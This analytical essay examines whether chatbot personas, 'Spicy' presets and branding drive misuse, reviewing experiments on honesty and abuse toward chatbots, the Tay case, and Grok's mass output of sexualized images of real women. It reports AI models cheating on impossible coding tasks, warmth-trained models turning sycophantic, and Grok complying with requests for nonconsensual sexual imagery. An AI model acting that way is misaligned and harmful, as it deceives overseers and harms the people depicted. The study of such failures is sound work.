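Whether a vague request leads to wrongdoing now depends heavily on which model receives it. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8% of its runs. Averaged across the 12 models, the violation rate was about 33% when the prompt demanded the result and only slightly lower, 29%, when it hinted. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found an even wider gap between more recent models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, with Claude Opus 5.5 cheating in none of 120 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 103 of 120.

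### Is a "Spicy" button a dial?

With a preset like the "Spicy" setting in xAI's Grok Imagine, as with the dial, the user picks a direction without specifying the act, and the label names something appealing rather than the wrong it might involve. If the dice results carry over, such a preset would draw more harmful requests than a text box with the same safeguards, and a blunter label would draw fewer. The size of the effect is unknown, because the two situations differ in ways that could make it larger or smaller.

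The most obvious difference is the victim. Cheating with the dial cost a research budget 25 cents at most. Someone who uploads a colleague's photo has already chosen a person to wrong, and can hardly blame the machine for that choice. They could still claim not to have known how far the preset would go, but that becomes less believable with repeated use. The tax study suggests that people will cheat a charity about as readily as a research team, but its participants typed their instructions, and the charity, the Red Cross, could not be humiliated as an individual could.

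An unfinished research program comes closer to testing this. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes experiments by Terrucha and Köbis in which people delegated to several kinds of AI, including some that users direct by setting a goal. When people delegated, they cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games, but they were more generous in the dictator game, which most resembles misuse. The summary gives no figures and doesn't separate goal-setting from the other controls. Even so, the dictator game result is a reason to doubt that a vague control makes people treat a powerless person worse.

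A preset can also change the safeguards, which the dial did not. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that Google lets developers who build on Gemini adjust its filters for sexual content and harassment, but always blocks certain core harms. If a "Spicy" button relaxes a filter and encourages a certain kind of request, it raises both the compliance rate and the attempt rate.

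A company's logs might not show what users intended. Rahwan points out that a record of someone asking a machine to maximize profit can't show whether they meant it innocently. A press of "Spicy" is just as ambiguous, and if the tool opens with that preset already on, the user may not have asked for anything. A preset could also make the logs look better, because people who would have typed "take her clothes off" might press the button instead. Explicit requests would then fall while the number of abusive images stayed the same or rose.

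## Does a chatbot's character change how people use it and what it agrees to?

A preset affects one request, whereas a chatbot's character affects the whole conversation. It may change what the user asks for, which affects the attempt rate, and what the model agrees to do, which affects the compliance rate. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, and few have used a mischievous character. Most of the comparisons are between chatbots that seem more or less human, female, polite or warm. The results are therefore better evidence on whether character matters at all than on the effects of a mischievous one.

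### Does a human-sounding machine keep people honest?

People who care what others think of them might behave better with a machine that seems like a person. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche tested this in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018). Each of their 468 participants in Zurich flipped a coin ten times, typically at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs for every winning flip they reported. Nobody could check the flips, so participants could lie without risk and earn up to 20 francs. Some reported to a live person by internet call or typed chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

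The researchers couldn't tell which individuals lied, so they estimated cheating for each group. Honest people should report wins on about half of their flips. If people report a share m of their losing flips as wins, the rate of reported wins is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1. People who called the automated system reported wins on 60.1% of their flips, so they lied about roughly 20% of the losing ones.

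| How people reported | People | Share of losing flips reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a person, without video | 152 | 7.6% |
| Typed chat with a person | 86 | 11.8% |
| Call to an automated voice | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 23.4% |

The recorded voice made little or no difference compared with the form. People were about as honest in a typed chat with a live person as they were on a call, so the presence of a person, rather than the sound of a voice, apparently restrained them. But the estimate for the recorded voice is imprecise. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%, so a modest benefit from the voice could have gone undetected.

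The size of the lies suggests that people were protecting their reputations. Claims of six or seven wins were about equally common whether people reported to a person or a machine. But 20.9% of those who reported to a machine claimed eight or more, compared with 8.4% of those who reported to a person. Honest flipping would produce that result 5.5% of the time. Those who reported to a person seem to have avoided claims that would sound suspicious, even though the listener couldn't have proved anything.

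Other experiments complicate this. In work cited by *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, people cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar that signaled awareness of the situation, even though it couldn't intervene. Perhaps people hold back when a machine seems to notice what they are doing, and a recorded voice reading out questions doesn't seem to notice. A joking chatbot does, but its jokes could suggest that it approves of cheating. None of these experiments gave the machine an attitude toward cheating, which is what worries critics about a mischievous persona.

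Maréchal and colleagues also found a selection effect, in which likely cheaters preferred the channel with nobody on the other end. In a second experiment, 380 new participants did one round of flips under identical conditions and then chose between a call and the online form for another round. They split almost evenly, but participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional win they had claimed in the first round.

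### Abuse aimed at the chatbot itself

Research on people who insult chatbots or talk to them about sex goes back further. Swearing at a program isn't misuse as defined here, because it wrongs nobody, but it can show whether a chatbot's character makes users less restrained.

De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analyzed conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that won the Loebner Prize in 2005. They found that 10% of the word stems in the conversations were abusive and that about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex. Because they studied only one chatbot, they couldn't tell how much of this was due to the chatbot's character.

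In *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) examined logs from nine chatbots and found that those presented as female received more sexual attention and more swear words than those presented as male. The logs can't rule out that different people talked to the female chatbots.

An experiment with labels gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labeled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or having no gender identity. The players also predicted what each partner would do, so the researchers could identify exploitation, which they defined as refusing to cooperate with a partner you expect to cooperate. Exploitation is closer to misuse than an ordinary refusal is, because the player knowingly gains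 at the partner's expense.

Exploitation made up 48.6% of refusals when the partner was labeled female and 18.4% when the partner was labeled male. People refused to cooperate with "female" partners less often, so the gap is smaller as a share of all choices (about 20% versus 11%). These figures combine human and AI partners, and the motive to exploit was most common against AIs labeled female. A one-word label on an otherwise featureless partner can therefore change how people treat it, and the female label brought out both the most cooperation and the most exploitation.

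Making a chatbot more human has mixed effects too. Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, compared a plain chatbot with a humanlike one that had a name, a gender and a picture, according to TU Dresden (2024). When both worked properly, the humanlike chatbot did not increase aggression among the 175 users. In a second experiment with 201 people, the chatbots made a series of errors, and frustration with the errors drove aggression. Seeming human directly increased that frustration, but also reduced it by making people more satisfied with the service. Frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words with the more humanlike chatbot.

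Rudeness to a chatbot may also have more to do with the user than with the chatbot. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* looked at 40 Twitter users who had posted either abusive or civil messages to one of two well-known robots, Bina48 and Sophia. Judging by 50 tweets from each user, those who had abused the robots were also more abusive in general, though the sample is tiny.

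### What the chatbot replies

A chatbot's character also shows in how it reacts to bad behavior. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to rate replies to verbal abuse, and polite refusals scored well with everyone. However, these ratings measure what onlookers find appropriate, not how abusive users would respond.

Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, measured what abusive users did after a chatbot replied to them. They ran the chatbot on Amazon's Alexa voice assistant for three months in 2020. The users were ordinary customers who didn't know which style of reply they would get. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot used one response strategy for the rest of the conversation. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.

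| Reply to an offensive remark | Conversations with another offense |
|---|---|
| Asked why the user had said it | 95.2% |
| Politely declined to discuss it | 91.8% |
| Criticized the remark, then changed the subject | 47.1% |
| Politely declined, then changed the subject | 46.6% |
| Sympathized with the user, then changed the subject | 43.2% |

The polite refusal that raters liked had almost no effect on repeat offenses by itself. Changing the subject halved their rate, and the chatbot's tone hardly mattered when it did so. The sympathetic reply did slightly better than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Changing the subject probably worked because the chatbot ended each change with a question, such as who the user's favorite musician was, which gave the user something else to talk about.

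The team didn't test joking replies, the closest match to a mischievous persona, because the competition that hosted the chatbot required the team to keep customers satisfied. It is also unclear how far the results apply to misuse. Someone who insults a voice assistant may be bored and easy to distract, but a question about music won't do much to deter a person set on getting a fake nude of a colleague.

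Another study also suggests that a chatbot's manner can affect feelings more than actions. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 360 people to discuss a charity with one of eight chatbots, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The combined personality had no detectable effect on decisions to donate. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With only about 45 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does show that a character's effect on behavior is hard to guess from how much people like it.

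### When the chatbot recommends lying

A mischievous chatbot might not only sound irreverent but also encourage people to misbehave. Two experiments tested such encouragement using real AI output. In each, the researchers paid people to write advice for or against lying about a die roll, trained a language model on their texts, and showed the model's advice to new participants just before they reported their own roll.

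The first study, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 1,572 advice takers. Participants worked in pairs and earned money only if both reported the same die roll, with higher rolls paying more, so lying could feel like helping a partner. The second, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-J, a larger open-source model. Its 1,817 participants each reported a die roll alone for 50p per dot, although only one in ten was paid. In both studies, honest reports would average 3.5.

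| Average roll reported | No advice | AI advice to be honest | AI advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, 2021 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.99 |
| Alone, 2023 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.59 |

Advice to be honest had no detectable effect in either experiment. Advice to lie raised the average reported die roll by 18% in the first experiment and 15% in the second. These percentages understate the increase in exaggeration, because honest reports would already average about 3.5. The amount above 3.5 roughly doubled, from 0.72 to 1.49 dots in the first experiment and from 0.48 to 1.09 in the second.

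It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or a machine. Telling people that an AI had written it didn't help either, although such labels are a common proposal for reducing AI's influence. In the second experiment, people reported an average of 4.61 when they knew an AI had written the advice and 4.59 when they had been told only that there was an even chance it had.

The advice probably gave people an excuse for something they already wanted to do. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read advice to lie rated exaggerating as more justifiable (41 versus 28) and more common (76 versus 67) than people who had read advice to be honest. They gave these ratings after the die roll, so some may have been defending a lie they had just told. Still, an excuse would explain the lopsided result, since people inclined to be honest don't need one, and a reminder to be honest offers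 nothing to people who want the money.

If the same holds for personas, a wholesome character would do little good even where a mischievous one does harm. The devil survey's results were lopsided in the same way. But both advice experiments used models that are weak by current standards. A current model might write more convincing advice in either direction, so the experiments don't settle whether honest advice from chatbots fails.

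These texts also differ from a chatbot's character because they explicitly recommended lying. A cheeky chatbot may only joke, which is a much weaker excuse. *The Influence of AI Personality on User Compliance and Ethical Behavior* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test of personality. An AI with a neutral, friendly, warmly authoritative or coldly authoritative manner would ask people to change a community vote in its favor, and later to lie to the researcher by denying that the AI had made a mistake. The requests would stay the same, and only the manner would vary. The paper reports no results, though, and none of its four personalities is mischievous.

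### The same model in a different character

Developers usually create a character by describing it in the system prompt or by training the model further on examples written in the desired tone. With either method, the character can affect what the model agrees to as well as its word choice, because a refusal may be out of character for the figure the model is playing.

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, assigned the chatbot a range of characters and found that some of them made its output up to six times as toxic. That figure is out of date, since it concerns a model from early 2023 and developers have changed their safeguards many times since. Toxicity also means rude or hateful language, which a model can produce without helping anyone to commit a crime. The study still shows that a character can change the content of a model's answers even when the underlying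 model stays the same.

A pleasant character can also make a chatbot less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad. Training models to sound colder didn't have this effect, so the warmth itself was probably responsible.

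The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so a friendlier tone does not simply weaken safeguards. The risk is more likely with ambiguous requests, where a model has to rely on what the user tells it. For example, whether an edited photo is abusive can depend on whether the person in it agreed, and a model that readily accepts false claims might also accept a false claim of consent. This is an inference from results on factual questions, and an experiment on consent could easily come out differently.

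As with Grok, comparisons of whole products are confounded, because an app that offers flirtatious or villainous characters will often also differ from a general assistant in its underlying model, its filters and the age of its users. A controlled test of how character affects compliance would give one model two characters, keep every filter in place and send both versions the same requests.

### Tay and XiaoIce

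The most famous example of a playful chatbot going wrong is Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 with the voice of an American teenager and the tagline "AI with zero chill" (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *From Fixed to Flexible*). Tay was meant to learn from its conversations. Users quickly got it to post racist and sexist messages, in some cases by asking it to repeat their own words, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

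Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which launched in 2014 and also had the character of a chatty teenage girl. In Microsoft's apology for Tay, Peter Lee put XiaoIce's audience at about 40 million people. Microsoft branded XiaoIce as a "sympathetic ear", and users widely embraced it. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues take the contrast with Tay as a sign of how much social framing and personality design matter.

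The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion. The characters were less alike than their ages suggest, since their taglines advertised one as unrestrained and the other as sympathetic. If that were the only difference, it would be good evidence that persona was a cause, but nearly everything else differed too.

Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users, which would mean that a small, motivated group made many attempts in a short time. Tay complied with many of them because its safeguards weren't designed for such an attack. Its replies appeared on a public network, where a successful provocation had an instant audience. Much of XiaoIce's conversation took place in private chats, where a user who got it to say something vile had a smaller audience. XiaoIce also operated under Chinese censorship, which gave both the company and its users reasons for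 caution. It had failures too, and in 2017 Tencent removed it from the messaging service QQ after it gave unpatriotic answers.

Zo, Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, is a better comparison. Released in December 2016, it also talked like a teenager, but it generally refused to discuss politics and religion. It had some embarrassing moments but stayed available until 2019. The company, the language and the character's rough age were the same as Tay's, and tighter safeguards seem to have prevented another failure on that scale. Zo also differed from Tay in other ways, including where people could talk to it, and Microsoft was watching closely after the scandal. Even so, the case suggests that a teenage persona alone wasn't enough to make a chatbot fail.

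Tay's tagline may still have made things worse. "Zero chill" sounds like a dare and could have attracted people who wanted to see how far the chatbot would go. But a famous company's new chatbot on a public network would have tempted pranksters even with a duller tagline, and nobody released such a version for comparison.

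## What did Grok's "spicy" mode and public image editing lead to?

Nearly ten years after Tay, Grok was another chatbot with an unruly character taking requests on the same social network, now called X. Its account there posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, 2025. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. People got these images by asking for them in public on X, not by using the "Spicy" button that critics often blame, which was in Grok's own app and website.

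### From "spicy questions" to a "Spicy" button

xAI presented Grok as irreverent from the start. Besides promising answers to "spicy" questions, the launch announcement of November 2023 told people not to use Grok if they hated humor, as Fortune (2023) reported. In August 2024 Grok gained an image generator without most of the industry's usual guardrails, and Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!", according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. Playful framing and weak safeguards therefore went together more than a year before the flood of images on X.

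The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X or xAI. They said xAI deliberately embraced sexual material to attract more users. It released sexualized AI companions, rolled back guardrails and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. Musk was promoting a metric called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. If the former employees are right, the racy framing and the weaker safeguards came from the same commercial decision.

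In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from text and turns them into short videos. Users choose among four video presets, "Custom", "Normal", "Fun" and "Spicy". *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (The Verge, 2025) describes a reporter's test that started from a generated picture of Swift in a skirt and top. The first "Spicy" video showed her topless, though the reporter had not asked for nudity. In further tests, some videos were only suggestive, but several removed most of her clothes.

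When the reporter typed a request for nude pictures, of Swift or of anyone else, Grok's image generator returned blank squares. Grok's preset gave the same reporter nudity that a typed request did not, so it plainly did more than encourage people to ask. This is better evidence about compliance than about attempts, since it shows what the tool did and not what most users wanted from it. It also comes from one reporter's handful of tests and compares a picture generator with a video generator, which may have had different filters.

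xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so the preset produced what the company's own rules banned. One safeguard did work in the reporter's tests. When the starting picture showed a child, "Spicy" added only ordinary movement.

The anti-sexual violence organization RAINN titled its response *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. Public data are too limited to show whether the preset led to much abuse or what its misuse rate was. Musk said that people had made more than 34 million images with Grok Imagine within days of its release, but xAI has not said how many became "Spicy" videos or how many of those showed real people. All the large counts of misuse cover what Grok's account posted on X.

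### The surge on X

Users on X asked Grok's account to undress people more and more often through December 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. On December 29, X launched a feature that made it easier to edit photos with Grok.

Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credits Musk with starting the bikini trend, which began with famous people and quickly spread to private individuals. Some users reportedly uploaded photos that were not already on X just to have Grok edit them.

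Conger and colleagues used data from an analytics company to compare the nine days from December 31 to January 8 with the nine days before. Grok posted 311,762 images in the earlier period and about fourteen times as many in the later one. This increase alone doesn't show that the misuse rate rose. If sexualized images of women also made up 41% of the earlier images, their number rose about fourteenfold while their share stayed the same. But even if all the earlier images had been such images, the 1.8 million in the later period would be almost six times as many.

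X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9, depending on the report. On January 14 it announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X blocked newly generated images of real people in such clothing only where they were illegal. These limits did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

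Reports of abuse have continued since. Reuters' reporters still got sexualized images in the test described earlier, and Fontana and colleagues found cases on X throughout their study in February and March. In June 2026, *WIRED* found that Grok still hosted sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. On November 23, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies.

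### What did each estimate count?

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and Musk appealed. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly between December 29 and January 8. It classified them with an AI tool and some manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%, which scales up to about 3 million.

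With a sample that large, sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The definition of a sexualized image matters far more. The CCDH counted any realistic image of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It did not look at users' requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so it couldn't tell an edited photo of a real woman from a picture of an invented one. According to SpaceDaily, it also didn't say how many images lacked the consent of the person shown. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualized images, not of NCII, although much of the commentary treats the two as the same.

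The *New York Times* estimate is lower mainly because it is narrower. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They left out men and children and describe the 41% figure as conservative.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the AI Forensics study that was the source of the 53% figure mentioned earlier, found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. That puts women in minimal attire at about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%. But TechSpot reports that Genevieve Oh, in a separate analysis, put the sexualized share at 85%.

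| | Period | Material | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25 – Jan. 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | Dec. 29 – Jan. 8 | 20,000 images | Sexualized images of anyone, including swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan. 1 – 7 | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Jan. 13 – 14 | Images on X | People in minimal attire | under 10% |
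| Fontana and colleagues | Feb. 19 – Mar. 27 | 50,041 conversations with an image | Explicit requests to sexualize a person that Grok carried out | 3% |

Fontana and colleagues come closest to counting misuse because they looked at the requests as well as the pictures. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexualized image of a real person. A human reviewer checked all of them and confirmed 1,526, which gives the 3.05% rate. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the photo. Excluding those cases lowers the rate to 2.94%.

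That rate is uncertain. One person made the final decisions, to spare others from seeing the material, and when three researchers separately labeled a test set, they sometimes disagreed about what was intimate or whether the person was real. The team also couldn't retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations. Those may have been worse than average, because X or the users could have deleted abusive images. But even if every one of them had been a case, the rate would have been about 5.8%, far below 65%.

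Estimates of how many images showed children are less certain than the headlines suggested. The CCDH classed 101 of its 20,000 images, or 0.5%, as sexualized images of likely children, and extrapolated to a total of 23,338. Because that total is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, most of them not in minimal attire. A manual check of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. Neither method can establish anyone's real age, and the two studies used different definitions. Of the CCDH's 101 images, 29 were still publicly accessible on X on January 15.

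### Did abuse fall from 65% to 3%?

The CCDH's 65% can't be compared with the 3% because, like the 53% discussed earlier, it covers a far wider category than NCII. It is also a share of images, while the 3% from Fontana and colleagues is a share of conversations in which Grok had made at least one image. The table therefore doesn't show that X's limits cut abuse by a factor of about 20.

The users differ too, because anyone with an account could ask Grok for an image in early January until the limit took effect, but only paying subscribers could by February. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same, because they have no comparable data from before the limits.

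The two AI Forensics figures are a fairer comparison because they use roughly the same measure, the share of images showing people in minimal attire. That share fell by at least four-fifths, from about half between December 25 and January 1 to under 10% by January 13 and 14. Minimal attire is not the same as abuse. Still, there was very probably a large decline, though not necessarily as large as the 65% and 3% figures imply.

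The paid limit alone probably can't explain that decline. Verified users, roughly the paying ones, accounted for 22% of Grok's images before the limit and nearly all afterwards. If free and paying users had wanted the same kinds of pictures, the limit would have cut the number of images by about 78% but left the share in minimal attire at half. For the limit alone to bring the share down to 10%, about 61% of free users' images would have had to show people in minimal attire, compared with 10% of paying users'. A difference that large seems unlikely, but nobody has published separate figures for the two groups.

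AI Forensics takes the decline as a sign that X had added safeguards. The timing doesn't quite fit, because X announced its main technical limits only on January 14, though it may have introduced some of them earlier. Users may also have tired of the joke by then, as they do with internet trends within a couple of weeks.

People also seem to have used Grok for pictures much less by the spring. At the end of December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok's account asked it for an image. In Fontana and colleagues' data, about 2.5% of conversations contained an image. Refusals account for some of the difference, because the December figure includes requests that didn't produce an image. But the number of abusive images could have fallen much further than their share of all images did.

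### Ordinary users or a determined few?

The 839 users behind Fontana and colleagues' cases, 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for an image, fall into three very unequal groups:

| Users | Number of users | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% |
| Others with at least two cases | 161 | 548 | 36% |
| One case each | 669 | 669 | 44% |

The nine most active users averaged 34 cases each in just over five weeks. A cheeky brand name seems unlikely to have turned them into people who do this. But 80% of the users appear only once, and together they account for more cases than the nine. If a tool's presentation tempts people who would normally behave decently, as the Zurich experiment on game names suggested it might, those people should be in this larger group.

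But a single case in the data doesn't mean that someone did it only once. The researchers had only a sample of Grok's conversations. If it included one conversation in ten, someone who had made ten abusive images would have about a 39% chance of appearing exactly once and a 35% chance of not appearing at all. The study also left out refusals, so a user with one success may have tried twenty times. So some of the 669 are probably more determined than they look.

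The period the data covers matters even more. By February the trend had passed, image requests cost money and X had blocked many of them. People who had joined in for fun in January would mostly have stopped, and any who continued would have had to subscribe. The remaining users were presumably keener than the January crowd, so the spring data can't show how many casual users took part in the surge.

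The surge almost certainly involved many people. Grok posted about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so 1,000 users would each have had to make 200 a day for nine days. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 per user, though that average includes harmless requests, and Bouchaud doesn't say how the images of people in minimal attire were distributed among users.

The large number of users could still be a selection effect. Many of them may have wanted such pictures for years without paying for a nudification app or learning to use one, and others may have come to X because they had heard what Grok would do. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on January 6 that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he didn't mention the images. To show that Grok changed people's behavior, a researcher would need to know what the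 same people had asked for on other tools, and nobody has that information.

Later reports suggest that Grok does attract people looking for sexual material. Herald Business reports that two former xAI employees told *The Information* that more than half of Grok's traffic involves pornographic images, videos or role-play. Consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, which Novak (2026) obtained through a freedom of information request, also suggest this. One of them is quoted in the article's title, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*. Neither report is evidence of misuse, because most adult material wrongs nobody, and people who complain to a regulator are not typical users. But a tool whose customers want fewer restrictions will probably also attract a disproportionate number of people who want to undress a colleague in a photo.

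Herald Business reports that some users apparently sent their requests for pornography to Grok's coding model because it was cheaper. This is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that presentation drives behavior, since coding models aren't marketed as sexy. At least some people seem to choose a tool for its price and what it will produce, without needing encouragement from its character.

### What changed at New Year?

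At least seven possible causes were present in this case, but they did not all begin at the same time, which makes them slightly easier to separate.

| Possible cause | In place before December 29? | Change around New Year |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellious, "spicy" branding | Yes, since 2023 | None reported |
| The "Spicy" preset | Yes, since August 2025, in Grok Imagine | None reported |
| Weak safeguards on images | Yes, since at least August 2024 | Tightened in January |
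| Pictures posted as public replies | Yes | None until the limits |
| Easier photo editing | No | Began December 29 |
| Musk's own bikini picture | No | Posted December 31 |
| A viral trend | Growing through December | Exploded around December 31 |

Grok's branding had been "rebellious" for two years, and its replies were already public, when the number of images suddenly rose fourteenfold, so neither can explain the rise by itself. Branding may still have been necessary, since the trend might never have caught on with a chatbot that people saw as a serious office assistant. This is hard to test because X has no other chatbot with the same features and a duller image.

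The new editing feature and Musk's posts came only two days apart. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to Musk's posts, whereas the CCDH started its count with the launch of the feature. The CCDH's figure for the 11 days from December 29 is about 4.6 million images, and the newspaper's figure for the nine days from December 31 is a little over 4.4 million. As a rough check, subtracting one from the other leaves between 120,000 and 220,000 images for December 29 and 30. At the average rate for the nine days before Musk's posts, two days would have produced about 69,000.

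Output may have roughly doubled, at least, after the feature arrived and before Musk posted. This result is fragile because an error of 1% to 3% in either total would erase it. If it holds, easier editing had an effect of its own. The much larger jump came after Musk's posts, but nobody can say how far the trend would have grown without them, since it was already spreading and news coverage soon publicized it further.

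Musk's bikini picture is the nearest thing in this case to a change in framing. Making a joke picture of yourself isn't misuse, but when the owner of a tool does it in public, he presents editing people's clothes as harmless fun and shows millions of users that the tool will do it. Presenting it as fun might change what people think is acceptable, which is what critics mean when they say that a mischievous tool encourages misuse. Showing that the tool will do it only informs people. The image counts can't separate these two effects.

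The evidence on safeguards is stronger. After X restricted what Grok's account would do and who could use it, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell sharply, with no reported change to Grok's name or character. Some of the decline may have happened because users lost interest in the trend, but it suggests that a company can greatly reduce this kind of abuse without making its chatbot less cheeky, much as Microsoft apparently did with Zo.

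Branding may also have weakened the safeguards. A company that sells a tool as "spicy" has to let it make some sexual material. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK. A filter can block all nudity without identifying who is in the picture, but Musk's rule requires it to classify the person as real or imaginary and as an adult or a minor, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Pfefferkorn similarly told Business Insider that a company without a hard line ends up with more gray areas. If branding did weaken the safeguards, part of the harm from weak safeguards is an indirect effect of branding, and an analysis that treats the two as competing explanations would understate branding's role.

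### xAI's account

Musk and his companies have mostly put the responsibility on users. On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. TechSpot reported that an X spokesperson repeated this and said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement. When X announced its technical limits in mid-January, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. X and xAI did not respond to questions from Conger and colleagues.

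Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that Grok's account also posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards". Such posts are weak evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or believed, because the account publishes text that the chatbot generates, often in reply to a user who has asked for an apology. News outlets nonetheless widely treated them as admissions by the company.

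Users typed the requests, which explains only the attempt rate, and the nine most active users in the spring clearly knew what they were doing. Bouchaud found that plain requests worked without any tricks, so the company was responsible for the compliance rate. It was also responsible for the sharing rate, because Grok's replies appeared in public automatically. X's decision to change the tool suggests that its users were not the only ones at fault.

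X probably has the data to answer many of the open questions. Its records should show how many requests Grok refused each day, how many of the people making requests were new to the service, and whether requests jumped on December 29 or December 31. In late 2025 Fontana and colleagues applied for access to X's data under the European Union's Digital Services Act. X turned them down, so they collected public conversations through ten accounts of their own.

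## Are apps that present themselves as harmless fun misused less?

If a mischievous persona encourages misuse, a harmless one might discourage it. Face-swap apps are a natural case to examine because developers mostly sell them as toys for putting a friend's face on a film star. Indicator quotes a typical store description: "Want to make your friends laugh? Then you've found the right app!" The same technique can also put a colleague's face on a naked body.

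Nobody has published a misuse rate for these apps, so there is no direct way to compare their users with Grok's. When researchers tested the apps, most produced NCII on request.

### What 155 face-swap apps would do

For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They tested the 155 that worked and let users upload both a face and a body to put it on. In each app, they tried four times to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. The pictures were all AI-generated and showed a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman.

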